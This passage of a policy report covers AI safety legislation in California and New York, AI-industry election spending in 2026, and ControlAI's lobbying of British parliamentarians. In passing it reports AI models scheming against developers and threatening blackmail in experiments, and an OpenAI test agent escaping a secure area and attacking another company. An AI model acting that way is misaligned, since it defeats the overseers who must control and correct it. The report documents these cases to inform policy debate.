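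Governor Newsom's veto message doesn't show how much the lobbying influenced him. Andreessen Horowitz had hired an old associate of his as a lobbyist, and Y Combinator had hired a lobbyist with close ties to him. He also had to consider California's AI industry, which he said included 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Any of these could have mattered as much as the reasons he gave.

### What survived in SB 53 and the RAISE Act

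After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts, including Li, for advice on regulating frontier models. Wiener used their work in a new bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a safety framework, report serious incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers. SB 53 kept SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 calculations but dropped the shutdown requirement, the annual audits, the ban on unreasonably risky releases and the special penalties for catastrophic harm.

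Late amendments made SB 53 even milder before it passed. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and exempted false statements made in good faith. They also made developers' assessments of models used only inside the company confidential, so the state receives summaries but the public does not. This confidentiality matters for loss of control because a company may use its most capable model internally long before releasing it.

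New York's RAISE Act followed a similar course. The legislature passed it in June 2025 with fines of up to $30 million and a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Before signing it that December, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban and cut the maximum fines to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law requires safety plans much like California's, but developers must report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents under SB 53.

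AI companies objected less to SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act than to SB 1047. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed. OpenAI asked California to count companies as compliant if they had accepted similar federal or European commitments. After Hochul signed the RAISE Act, both companies spoke well of it but still called for a national law. The disclosure rules required little new work from them, since they already published safety frameworks. Other parts of the industry pushed for federal preemption and spent money campaigning against the RAISE Act's sponsor.

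### When AI becomes a party issue

The retreat from liability to disclosure resembles what happened to earlier state laws on AI. For *How New Issues Become Polarized* (2026), Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff surveyed 129 state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022 and studied four laws passed between 2019 and 2022. They found that the parties agreed about AI's dangers in general but divided over particular remedies. Sixty-five percent of the legislators thought it was better to start regulating AI immediately than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. But 67% of Democrats preferred formal government regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans, and Republicans gave much more weight to the views of private companies.

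The four laws show how a bill can gain or lose the other party's votes. In Idaho, a Republican's bill on software that assesses defendants before trial first required proof that the software was free of bias. When other legislators disputed that such bias existed, he dropped the requirement and asked only for transparency, and the bill passed unanimously. Illinois legislators of both parties agreed in 2019 that employers must tell applicants when AI analyses their video interviews. Two years later, some Republicans opposed an amendment that made employers report applicants' race.

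In 2021, Colorado passed a law on discrimination by insurers' algorithms on a party-line vote, after insurance associations opposed it and civil rights groups supported it. The next year, a stricter law on facial recognition won some Republican votes after six academics testified for it and the industry sent only two witnesses against it. Jacobson and colleagues suggest that AI developers were poorly organised in state capitals at the time. They also suggest that the developers' lobbying has since become more coordinated, and the campaign against SB 1047 supports this.

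They also warn that agreement on mild measures can be a "pseudo-consensus". Republicans may accept a disclosure rule to head off stronger rules, while Democrats accept it as a first step towards them. SB 53 could be an agreement of this kind between companies and safety campaigners, who may disagree again as soon as someone proposes audits or liability.

The study is a limited guide to catastrophic risk. Only about 2% of the legislators invited to the survey took part, and none were from California. All four laws concerned present uses of AI, and the researchers chose only bills that had passed. Opinion on SB 1047 did not split neatly by party. In the joint poll, 68% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans supported it, and its most powerful opponents were a Democratic governor and Democrats in Congress.

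## AI money in the 2026 US elections

The state laws SB 53 and the RAISE Act impose duties about catastrophic risk that no federal statute imposes. Congress could override both, because a valid federal law prevails over conflicting state laws (preemption). Since 2025, the Trump administration and much of the AI industry have sought a national law or order that would set state AI rules aside. In the 2026 elections, wealthy people in the industry also spent tens of millions of dollars to influence who would sit in the Congress that might pass such a law. A rival network, which drew much of its money from Anthropic and its staff, backed candidates who wanted stronger rules.

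### Attempts to override state AI laws

The first attempt to block state AI laws was a moratorium in President Trump's 2025 tax bill, which in its last version would have stopped states from regulating AI for five years. Bloomberg Government's *State Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption* (2025) cites an estimate that it would have blocked at least 200 state laws, on subjects from deepfakes to self-driving cars. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it (Axios, *What Trump could do next on state AI laws*, 2025). Republican leaders then considered adding a similar measure to the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass. In December, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise conceded that the bill "wasn't the best place" for it (Bloomberg Government, *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress*, 2025).

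Nine days later, Trump acted by executive order. A president cannot repeal a state law, so the Trump administration's *Executive Order 14365* (2025) put indirect pressure on states. It directed the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. It told the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws and withhold some broadband money from the states that had them. It also directed Trump's advisers to draft a preemption law for Congress that would leave in place state rules on child safety and on states' own use of AI.

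By late November 2026, these steps had not overridden any state law, though they may have weakened one. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act. Colorado replaced the act with a milder law before any court ruled. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, said the new version dropped many important safety and testing requirements.

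The attempt most directly relevant to catastrophic risk began in Congress in June 2026, when Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft bill that would set federal safety rules and preempt state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). More than 200 state legislators, almost evenly split between the parties, asked Congress to remove the preemption.

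The FRONTIER Act, the version that Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July, was narrower. It would have barred states from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing or incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists SB 53 and the RAISE Act among its targets. The bill would thus have replaced state laws written to prevent a catastrophe with federal duties, while leaving most state AI laws in place. On 19 November Trahan instead proposed a federal "floor", which would let stricter state laws stand.

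### Two networks and their donors

A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited amounts for or against candidates, as long as it works independently of their campaigns. It must report its donors and spending to the Federal Election Commission. Many super PACs have a partner nonprofit, which does not have to name its donors. NOTUS (2026), a news outlet, explains that such a nonprofit can run advertisements about a candidate with little disclosure if it avoids phrases such as "vote for" or "defeat". It can also give money to a super PAC, which then reports the nonprofit as the donor, not the people who funded it.

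Leading the Future, the larger of the two networks, launched in August 2025. It promised to support candidates of either party who wanted a "national regulatory framework for AI", which NOTUS calls an industry euphemism for stopping states from enforcing their own AI laws. It also threatened to spend against candidates whose policies would "stifle innovation" or help China overtake the United States, according to Politico's *Silicon Valley’s anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor*.

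In January 2026 the network announced that it had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, but its main super PAC's filing showed $50.3 million. The difference may be pledges and gifts to the nonprofit arm. Nearly all of the money in the filing came from four people, who gave $12.5 million each: Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president; his wife, Anna; and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. The Brockmans gave their own money, though reporters often describe it as OpenAI's. By November Andreessen and Horowitz had each given $25 million, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

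Even campaign finance filings have gaps. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), the news site The Intercept found that Leading the Future had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, and a watchdog group alleges that this breaks disclosure rules.

Public First formed a few months after Leading the Future, to counter it. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, is one of Public First's leaders. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* reports that its nonprofit, Public First Action, received $20 million from Anthropic in 2026 and has ties to three super PACs, one of which backs Democrats and another Republicans. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave $1 million.

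*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave the nonprofit money on the condition that it not be spent on elections. But between April and June, the nonprofit gave nearly $10 million to its Democratic super PAC. If the condition covered all of Anthropic's gifts, that money came from other donors, whom the nonprofit does not have to name. Even so, a restricted gift can indirectly help fund an election campaign by covering other expenses, which leaves the nonprofit more unrestricted money to spend on the campaign.

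Groups that favour AI regulation raised less than groups on the industry's side but spent faster. By late June they had spent nearly $28 million on the elections, compared with the industry side's $22 million, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026). At the end of June, Public First's three super PACs had about $2 million left between them, while Leading the Future's main account held $31.5 million.

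### The Bores race in New York

Much of the early money went to a single race, the June Democratic primary for an open House seat in Manhattan. One of the candidates was Alex Bores, the state assemblyman who had sponsored the RAISE Act. Leading the Future named him as its first target in November 2025. He was far behind the leading candidates at the time, and Weigel (2025), in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, thought the attack had boosted his campaign.

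Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Bores. Super PACs that favour regulation spent $18 million to $19 million for him, including $12 million to $15 million from Public First's network, depending on the source. Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, gave $10 million to support another assemblyman, Micah Lasher. Published totals for the AI money differ because Sledge's $21.3 million covers only the two main networks, while Rogelberg's $27 million includes smaller groups on Bores's side.

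Lasher won with 39% of the vote and Bores came second. Leading the Future had defeated Bores, but Lasher was no friendlier to the industry. He had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and, unlike Bores, wanted a moratorium on building data centres. On election night he told the AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you". Dean Ball, who had worked on the joint poll about SB 1047 and was about to join OpenAI, wrote that it wasn't crazy to argue that Leading the Future should have backed Bores.

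Each network's allies interpreted the result differently. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for regulation, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before the attacks, and that the backlash brought him "within a few thousand votes" of the seat (Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*). Carson called the loss a tactical defeat but a strategic victory. Adam Kovacevich, who heads the industry group Chamber of Progress, dismissed this as spin after a failure.

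The backlash may have been real, but Calvin's figures are not enough to establish its size, because Bores's allies spent more than twice as much promoting him as Leading the Future spent opposing him while he was rising in the polls. Bores still lost, and Lasher had been the favourite before the vote, so the race is poor evidence that either side's spending decided the result.

### Primaries and the November election

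In the other primaries, Leading the Future mostly chose candidates who seemed likely to win. In March it spent at least $500,000 on each of three Republicans in Republican-leaning districts, and all three won their primaries. Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026) said this all but guaranteed three new allies in Congress, but one of them, Laurie Buckhout of North Carolina, lost in November. Public First's results that night were less clear. Three of its candidates in Texas went to runoffs, and a North Carolina Democrat on whom it had spent $1.6 million led by just over 1,000 votes.

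The two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, 42% of it on Bores. Both then became far more cautious. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and had just over $20 million left at the end. In all, AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats.

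Molly White's *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (2026) lists the competitive races decided by the morning after the vote. Some of the AI money in those races dates from the primaries.

| Race | AI group and spending | Did its side win in November? |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future: nearly $4.1 million for Darline Graham (R) | No |
| North Carolina 1st District | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R) | No |
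| North Carolina 1st District | Guardrails Alliance: $612,000 against Buckhout | Yes |
| Colorado 8th District | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Yes |
| Alabama 2nd District | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) | No |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First: $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) | Yes |
| Iowa, Kansas, Maine and Michigan Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: about $2 million for four Republicans | No, in all four |

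Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC funded by tech workers, wants stricter AI rules. White describes Alliance for a Better Future as a conservative AI group. Stan gives a higher figure for the South Carolina spending, $4.8 million. Annie Andrews, Graham's opponent there, had mocked Graham as "Data Center Darline".

Every losing candidate in the table was a Republican, in a year when Democrats won control of Congress (Chow 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*), so the losses may not be a rebuke to the industry. A Republican without an AI group's support would probably have struggled in the same places. Public First had a better record than Leading the Future in these races, but five bets are too few for a meaningful comparison, and Public First's win in Colorado was against a Republican.

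Win rates are even less informative when a group chooses safe races. Leading the Future modelled itself on Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that reported backing the winner in 92% of its 2026 races. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) separates those races by how close they were expected to be. Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were the favourites and 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Choosing whom to back in those 18 races by coin toss would have produced nine wins on average, for an overall win rate of 90%.

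A donor may still benefit from spending that made no difference to the result, because the new member of Congress may feel grateful for the help, but a win rate doesn't measure gratitude either.

### What voters wanted, and how much they cared

Polls suggest that most voters wanted more regulation than the industry's allies did. In the Annenberg survey that summer, majorities of both heavy AI users and non-users thought government had done too little. For *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute asked 1,007 likely voters more specific questions on 10 and 11 June. The institute favours regulation, and it recruited respondents from opt-in online panels. It reports a margin of error of 4.2 points.

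One question asked respondents to choose between mandatory safety standards and no regulation, and 78% chose the standards while 8% chose no regulation. The description of the standards mentioned preventing bioweapons and stopping AI from evading human control, whereas the no-regulation option left responsibility for illegal activity with users. Hardly anyone in the campaign publicly defended having no regulation, and even Leading the Future said it wanted a national framework with "strong and smart guardrails". The result shows that voters rejected having no rules, but not which network's programme they preferred.

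The question about state laws came closer to the dispute. Sixteen percent would have barred states from regulating AI, 50% would have let states act until Congress passed a law, and 20% would have let states set their own rules indefinitely. The institute combines the last two groups and reports that 70% wanted states to keep some authority. But people who would let states act only until Congress does might accept a federal law that replaces state laws. On that reading, 66% were open to some kind of preemption, but most of them opposed measures like the 2025 moratorium that preempt state laws without replacing them.

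Respondents also agreed, by 84% to 7%, that the risk of losing control of AI is serious and that Congress should make sure someone addresses it. Questions that ask people to agree with a statement tend to produce high agreement, so the figure probably exaggerates their concern. It also doesn't show that anyone would change their vote over the risk. The firm Blue Rose Research asked more than 6,000 people about 39 issues and found that AI had gained the most importance but still ranked 29th. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) likewise notes that AI was rarely the headline issue in the campaign.

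Voters did act on AI projects near their homes, siding against data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures held on the same day as the congressional elections. Those votes were about construction, and someone could oppose a data centre without thinking about bioweapons or loss of control. Politicians would be going well beyond the evidence if they read the results as a public demand for action on catastrophic risk, at least for an election in which economic and local grievances were voters' main motivation.

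### Whether the money changed what legislators did

Both networks wanted to influence politicians as well as voters. Kovacevich told Rogelberg that Leading the Future wanted to show legislators that they would be attacked if they pushed for regulation without the industry's input, while Public First wanted to show them that they could count on support. Leading the Future's threat could work even if it never cost anyone an election, because a frightened legislator may not introduce a bill, and nobody keeps a record of the bills legislators decide not to write.

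There are some signs that politicians fear AI money. Wilkins, in *Democrats Warned Not to Upset Multi-Million Dollar AI Lobbyists*, quotes a warning that for many Democrats "it is going to be easier to say nothing". This is a prediction, not an example of a politician who gave way.

The signs of defiance are more concrete. State legislators kept introducing hundreds of AI bills while Leading the Future was attacking Bores for the law he had sponsored. A week before his primary, 98 Republican and 104 Democratic state legislators sent Congress a letter against preemption, which Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) describes. In Utah, the White House had pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, to drop an AI transparency bill. He campaigned against AI super PACs and won his June race for the state Senate. Other legislators may have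 kept quiet, but the threat plainly did not stop state legislative work on AI.

Leading the Future appears to have reached a similar conclusion. After the New York primary, a person familiar with its strategy told Politico that the group was unlikely to attack another candidate in the same way. In October, Sam Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

Carson claims that his network had a larger effect by pressuring OpenAI to distance itself from Leading the Future. OpenAI had also begun to support stricter state measures and mandatory federal reviews of the most capable models. But over the same months the White House had become more interested in regulating such models, so OpenAI had other reasons to change its position.

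Trahan is the best-documented case of a legislator changing position, and campaign money is not the obvious cause. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption. LawAI, a research group on AI law, reports that Trahan said she joined him because of the announcement of Mythos, an Anthropic model with exceptional hacking abilities. She proposed protecting stricter state laws only after Democrats had won both chambers and no longer needed to offer Republicans as much in return for a bill. Trump could still veto a bill with that protection.

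## Briefing British parliamentarians on superintelligence

ControlAI, a small nonprofit campaign group in Britain, wants to stop anyone from developing superintelligence because it believes superintelligence could cause human extinction. In late 2024 it began offering individual briefings to MPs in the elected House of Commons, peers in the unelected House of Lords, and members of the devolved legislatures in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. It had no contacts in Parliament and about three staff for the work.

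### What happens in a meeting

Most of the evidence about the briefings comes from Leticia García Martínez, the adviser who led them. She writes in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025) that many meetings began with an unsolicited email and several reminders. Two ControlAI staff usually attended, and the politician sometimes brought an aide. A briefing lasted about 45 minutes.

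García Martínez starts with the 2023 extinction statement and its list of signatories. She reasons that if she just told a politician that AI might cause extinction, the politician would ask how, and she lacks the standing to answer convincingly. So she hands over the list, says who Hinton and Bengio are, and points out the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

She then explains that AI is "grown, not built", because developers train a neural network instead of writing its rules. She cites a remark by Dario Amodei that people may understand 3% of how these systems work, and an experiment by Apollo Research, a testing organisation, in which models schemed against their developers. She compares AI with bridges, medicines and aircraft, whose makers must show that their products are safe before the public uses them. To show that voters care, she brings press articles and a YouGov poll,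 run with ControlAI, in which 87% of respondents wanted developers to prove their systems safe before release.

Finally, she asks the politician to sign a statement. According to the statement, Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called the risk of extinction a global priority. Its signatories praise specialised AI for science and medicine, but say that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". They ask the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI systems.

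MPs and aides who saw the statement early on predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". But signatories affirm only that other people have warned of extinction, and need not expect it themselves. The statement does not ask for a ban, and the Labour government had already promised the one thing it demands, so a Labour MP could sign without opposing the party. García Martínez says she later discussed a prohibition with supporters as they came to understand the issue. The number of signatories therefore does not show how many politicians want to prohibit superintelligence.

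### What the politicians knew and asked

García Martínez estimated in 2025 that 80–85% of the parliamentarians she had met were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using ChatGPT for simple tasks such as getting help with a speech. Their aides knew slightly more, though one told her that ChatGPT was only good for chicken recipes, "and not even very good ones". Aides also had little time to learn. An MP typically has three to five staff, many of them busy with constituents' problems, and some peers have none.

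García Martínez later wrote in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that parliamentarians were very surprised to learn that no engineer programs a model to deceive its users or resist being shut down. Someone who thinks of AI as ordinary software would assume that an engineer had written such behaviour on purpose and could delete it. The surprise suggests that many politicians did not know this basic fact, on which most arguments about loss of control depend.

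Some parliamentarians objected that company heads exaggerate how powerful AI is in order to attract investors. García Martínez answers by citing Hinton's departure from Google and employees who risked millions of dollars in shares to give similar warnings. One parliamentarian believed that a company's board would stop any project with unacceptable risks. Others assumed that a system would have to be conscious or evil to scheme, and some doubted that governments could control AI after failing to control social media. Another interrupted García Martínez to ask, "what can I do about it?" After that, she began to suggest next steps earlier in her meetings.

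She found that party mattered less than personal background, such as whether someone had studied computer science, worked on problems like climate change that need international cooperation, or had a child in the technology industry. She had expected Conservative and Labour politicians to react differently. This is her impression, not a count, but it fits the pattern among American state legislators, who divided by party mainly over remedies, which ControlAI's statement hardly mentions.

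### How many signed, and how fast

Between September 2024 and February 2026, García Martínez gave 140 introductory briefings, 126 to parliamentarians in person and 14 only to their staff. MPs made up 42% of the sample, peers 35% and members of the devolved legislatures 22%. By 5 May 2026 the statement had 125 signatories, 93 at Westminster and 32 in the devolved legislatures, according to an Effective Altruism Forum post co-written by lgonza, a pseudonymous member.

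The House of Commons has 650 members and the House of Lords roughly 800, so the 93 signatories in Parliament were between 6% and 7% of its members. The forum post gives 8.9%, apparently because it divides all 125 signatories by the membership of Westminster alone. The other 32 signatories were about 11% of the 279 members of the devolved legislatures, which cannot pass the UK-wide regulation proposed in the statement.

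García Martínez describes recruitment in stages. The first ten supporters were the hardest to find because nobody wanted to be first. The number then grew steadily with each briefing. Once it reached 40 to 50, recruitment sped up as supporters introduced her to colleagues, MPs saw people they trusted taking part, and more constituents wrote to their MPs. She gives no dates for these stages, but supporter counts published at different times by ControlAI and in the forum post allow a rough check.

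| Period | Supporters at the end | New supporters per month |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 to mid-May 2025 | About 24 (a third of the 70 or so briefed) | About 4 |
| Mid-May 2025 to January 2026 | More than 110 | About 10 |
| February to early May 2026 | 125 | At most 5 |

The January count comes from Andrea (2026), who reported the campaign's results for ControlAI. Recruitment sped up in 2025 but then slowed. In late July, *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) still put the number at "more than 125". ControlAI may have run out of easily persuaded politicians, or turned its attention to legislation.

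It is plausible that politicians followed their colleagues, because Zelizer found that American legislators who shared an office did the same. The forum post's figures also give this explanation some indirect support. About 48.5% of the politicians who had not already backed the campaign signed after a meeting. If that rate applied to all 160 or so meetings, the briefings produced about 78 signatures, and nearly 50 people signed without a briefing or before one. The campaign attributes only five to ten signatures to constituents' emails, so colleagues may account for many of the rest. But García Martínez names other possible causes, including sexualised deepfakes and the visible pace of AI development, and she had also been improving her pitch.

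### What the signatures can show

Unlike Zelizer's experiments, ControlAI's campaign has no comparison group. Some of the politicians who signed might have done so anyway after reading about superintelligence in a newspaper, and nobody knows how many similar politicians became concerned about it without meeting ControlAI.

The conversion rate also comes from an unusually willing group. Andrea says the British campaign began by contacting all lawmakers, of whom there are about 1,700 if the devolved legislatures are included. García Martínez met 126 of them, or about 7%. Someone who agrees to spend 45 minutes on the dangers of AI is probably more open to the message than someone who ignores four emails, so a campaign that met every lawmaker should not expect half to sign.

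García Martínez calls a public stance a verifiable signal that politicians understand the issue and care about it. A stance is good evidence that they are willing to be associated with the campaign, since a politician who thought the warnings absurd would be unlikely to sign. It is weaker evidence that they understand the issue, because ControlAI did not test what politicians knew before or after a briefing and, if the estimate above is right, more than a third of signatories had not been briefed when they signed.

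### Comparison with other campaigns

The forum post compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns, chosen for variety in method, size and political setting. It covers how fast each recruited supporters, how many staff it had and what advantages it started with. The comparison is not fully independent, because its authors belong to Torchbearer Community, which some ControlAI staff helped to found, and ControlAI commented on the draft. The post discloses both connections and concludes that ControlAI deserves more funding.

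The post's ranking of ControlAI "at or near the top" for speed of recruitment depends on counting MPs, peers and devolved politicians together. Several of the other campaigns recruited only MPs, and two of the eight recruited local councillors or voters instead. The table uses the post's figures to compare MPs alone. ControlAI's 93 Westminster signatories were split almost equally between the two houses, so it recruited about 46 MPs.

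| Campaign | MPs recruited | Duration | MPs per year | Staff working on Parliament |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big Ask, for a climate law | 412 | 3.5 years | About 118 | 10–20 |
| People's Pledge, for a referendum on the European Union | 87 | 1 year | 87 | 3–5 |
| Zero Hour, for a climate and nature bill | 192 | 5.5 years | About 35 | 1–2 |
| ControlAI | About 46 | 16 months | About 35 | About 3 |
| Conservative Environment Network | 130 at its peak | 15 years | About 9 | 3–5 |

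On this measure, ControlAI was no faster than Zero Hour and much slower than the People's Pledge, which had a similar number of parliamentary staff. But the other campaigns had advantages. Before the People's Pledge began, 61% of the public already wanted a referendum, and Boris Johnson signed within ten days. Friends of the Earth, which ran the Big Ask, had about 200,000 people writing to their MPs, and the MPs only had to add their names to a parliamentary motion. Few politicians had heard of superintelligence when ControlAI began, so its record is impressive for a small group.

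The Big Ask also won legislation, which ControlAI has not. The government put a climate bill in its programme 18 months after the campaign launched, and the bill became law in 2008.

### Is this lobbying?

ControlAI's staff meet legislators privately, present one side of a disputed question and ask for support, which is lobbying in the ordinary sense. García Martínez does not really dispute this, but replies that technology companies already lobby with far greater resources, which gives people worried about the risks more reason to meet politicians directly. Several MPs and their aides told her that technology firms often lobbied them about AI's benefits, and that hearing from someone concerned with the risks was refreshing. She also advises campaigners never to change their message to please a party, and to admit when a question is outside their expertise.

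According to the forum post, government ministers held at least 530 recorded meetings with the AI industry and its allies between late 2024 and the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. At the department responsible for AI, industry representatives outnumbered others by almost nine to one. These figures cover only ministers, whereas ControlAI mostly briefed politicians outside the government. MPs do not have to disclose their meetings, so nobody can tell how many of those ControlAI briefed had also heard from a company.

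The reply justifies having a counterweight to the industry, but the briefing is still not balanced. García Martínez treats it as settled that superintelligence cannot be developed safely, though some experts disagree. Her advice on handling doubts is mostly about how to overcome them. Politicians have more neutral sources, such as the 15-minute briefing on AI's benefits and risks that the House of Lords Library published before a debate in January 2026. But the library does not send politicians repeated emails, and few politicians have staff with time to read what it publishes.

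### Two debates in the House of Lords

The January debate was the first of two that ControlAI counts among its results. On 8 January Lord Fairfax, a Conservative, asked how the government would keep advanced AI controllable. The head of MI5, the domestic security service, had warned that autonomous systems might evade human oversight. Fairfax wanted the government to recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent its development in Britain and seek an international ban. In the record published by Parallel Parliament (2026), he thanks ControlAI for helping him prepare his speech.

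Andrea's claim that ControlAI's coalition "led to" the debates is only partly convincing. Fairfax said he had been interested in the subject since his twenties and had spoken about it in the Lords two years earlier, before the briefings began. ControlAI probably had more influence on how many people spoke and what they said than on his decision to raise the issue.

ControlAI's influence on what peers said is easy to see. García Martínez chooses arguments that politicians can repeat, and several peers repeated them. Baroness Foster, formerly Northern Ireland's first minister, said that AI systems are grown, not built piece by piece. Lord Goldsmith quoted Amodei's 3% figure. Baroness Ritchie credited ControlAI's advisers with her understanding that "no technical solution is in sight", then asked the minister whether the government agreed.

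Some peers also went beyond the briefing. Goldsmith pointed out that advanced AI depends on scarce chips and the few machines that can make them, and asked whether data centres should have emergency shutdown systems. Baroness Harding proposed an inquiry modelled on the Warnock committee, which in the 1980s recommended a 14-day limit on embryo research when scientists could keep embryos alive for only a couple of days. Baroness Bennett, a Green, doubted that today's methods would lead to human-level AI and talked instead about power cuts and damaged undersea cables.

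On 29 January Lord Hunt, a Labour peer who also thanked ControlAI, asked about plans for an international moratorium on superintelligence. Of the ten peers who spoke before the minister, five favoured a moratorium or prohibition, and the other five opposed it or doubted that it would work (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Lord Tarassenko, an engineering professor, thought it would be unenforceable and wanted the government to consult on legally requiring companies to open their models to safety tests. Baroness Neville-Jones thought a moratorium highly desirable but impossible while Donald Trump was president. Lord Markham feared that a one-sided halt would let North Korea or al-Qaeda build superintelligence first, although Hunt had asked for an international agreement.

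The two Conservatives who spoke that day were doubtful, but two other Conservatives, Fairfax and Goldsmith, had called for a prohibition three weeks earlier. This supports García Martínez's view that party matters little so far. Tarassenko's dissent suggests that a technical background can make a politician more interested in the issue without making them agree with ControlAI.

Peers clearly understood that experts were worried about AI, but some made errors about how worried the experts were and which systems concerned them. Lord Strasburger said that a majority of AI researchers in a 2022 survey gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction, but did not mention that the median answer to a similar question a year later was 5%. The Bishop of Hereford described systems that had threatened blackmail in experiments as early examples of "super AI", though they were ordinary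 models in a contrived test.

### The government's answers

Ministers gave much the same reply in both debates. They said existing regulators should oversee most AI where people use it, such as in healthcare or finance. They also pointed to the AI Security Institute, which had tested more than 30 models, and to a fund of up to £15 million for research on keeping advanced AI under control. When Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, asked whether this gave developers of general-purpose AI a free pass, Lord Leong, speaking for the government, said it was still working out at which level to regulate. On 29 January Baroness Lloyd declined to speculate about future legislation. She argued that Britain would be safest if it became a leader in developing and using AI. Hersey's *UK govt counters AI superintelligence moratorium call with strategic safety push* (2026), in the trade publication MLex,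 described this as a rejection of the moratorium.

Regulating how people use AI does not address the danger ControlAI describes, which could arise inside a developer's data centre before anyone else uses the model. The government's answer had changed little by May. Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions Debate* (2026) records an MP asking what would replace voluntary commitments, given warnings that AI could pose an existential risk. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, again cited rules on how people use AI, then added new powers over illegal content from chatbots.

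### The "kill switch" amendment

On 18 March 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel, who had signed ControlAI's statement, proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill. He drafted it with the group's input, and 11 other MPs sponsored it: seven from Labour, two Conservatives, one from Plaid Cymru and one independent. UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) would have allowed regulations that gave a minister "last-resort powers" to order the shutdown of data centres or the AI systems they run.

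The minister would have needed reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had caused or contributed to a failure or breach of important computer networks, and that this posed a catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risks included large-scale disruption of essential services, serious damage to national security, and severe, large-scale harm to human life. The minister would have had to explain any order to Parliament within seven days. Data centre operators would have had to install shutdown equipment and practise using it. They could have asked the High Court for relief, including compensation, after some emergency actions. The government would have had to report every six months on possible causes of such emergencies, including the development of superintelligent AI.

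Sobel told the Commons in June that the power would also cover the development of superintelligence in British data centres, and could be used when there was enough evidence that something would go wrong (Parallel Parliament's *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate* (2026)). The text was narrower, because it required a network to have already been compromised by an AI system available to many people in Britain or to providers of essential services. It would not have covered a model that a company was still testing privately. This gap matters because in July, as Ahmed reports, an agent that OpenAI was testing escaped from a secure area and attacked another AI company. The power also would not have applied to data centres abroad, where companies run many of the models that Britain uses.

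The UK AI kill switch amendment lists systems that can escape human oversight and threaten national security, including systems "described as" superintelligent. This recognises superintelligence as a possible threat, but a court could not use it to determine which systems are superintelligent. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* nevertheless says the amendment defines superintelligence, possibly for the first time in any law.

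MPs debated Sobel's amendment alongside many others on 16 June. They voted on only three, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, and Sobel's was not among them. The bill passed the Commons without it.

The government later moved somewhat in the same direction. Howse (2026) reports in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* that in early September ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks. The campaign may have contributed, since it had kept the issue in front of ministers for months. But Britain had also gained a new prime minister and an AI minister who attends cabinet, and OpenAI's escaped agent had given the government a concrete reason to act apart from the campaign's briefings.

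## National security officials and government testing of models

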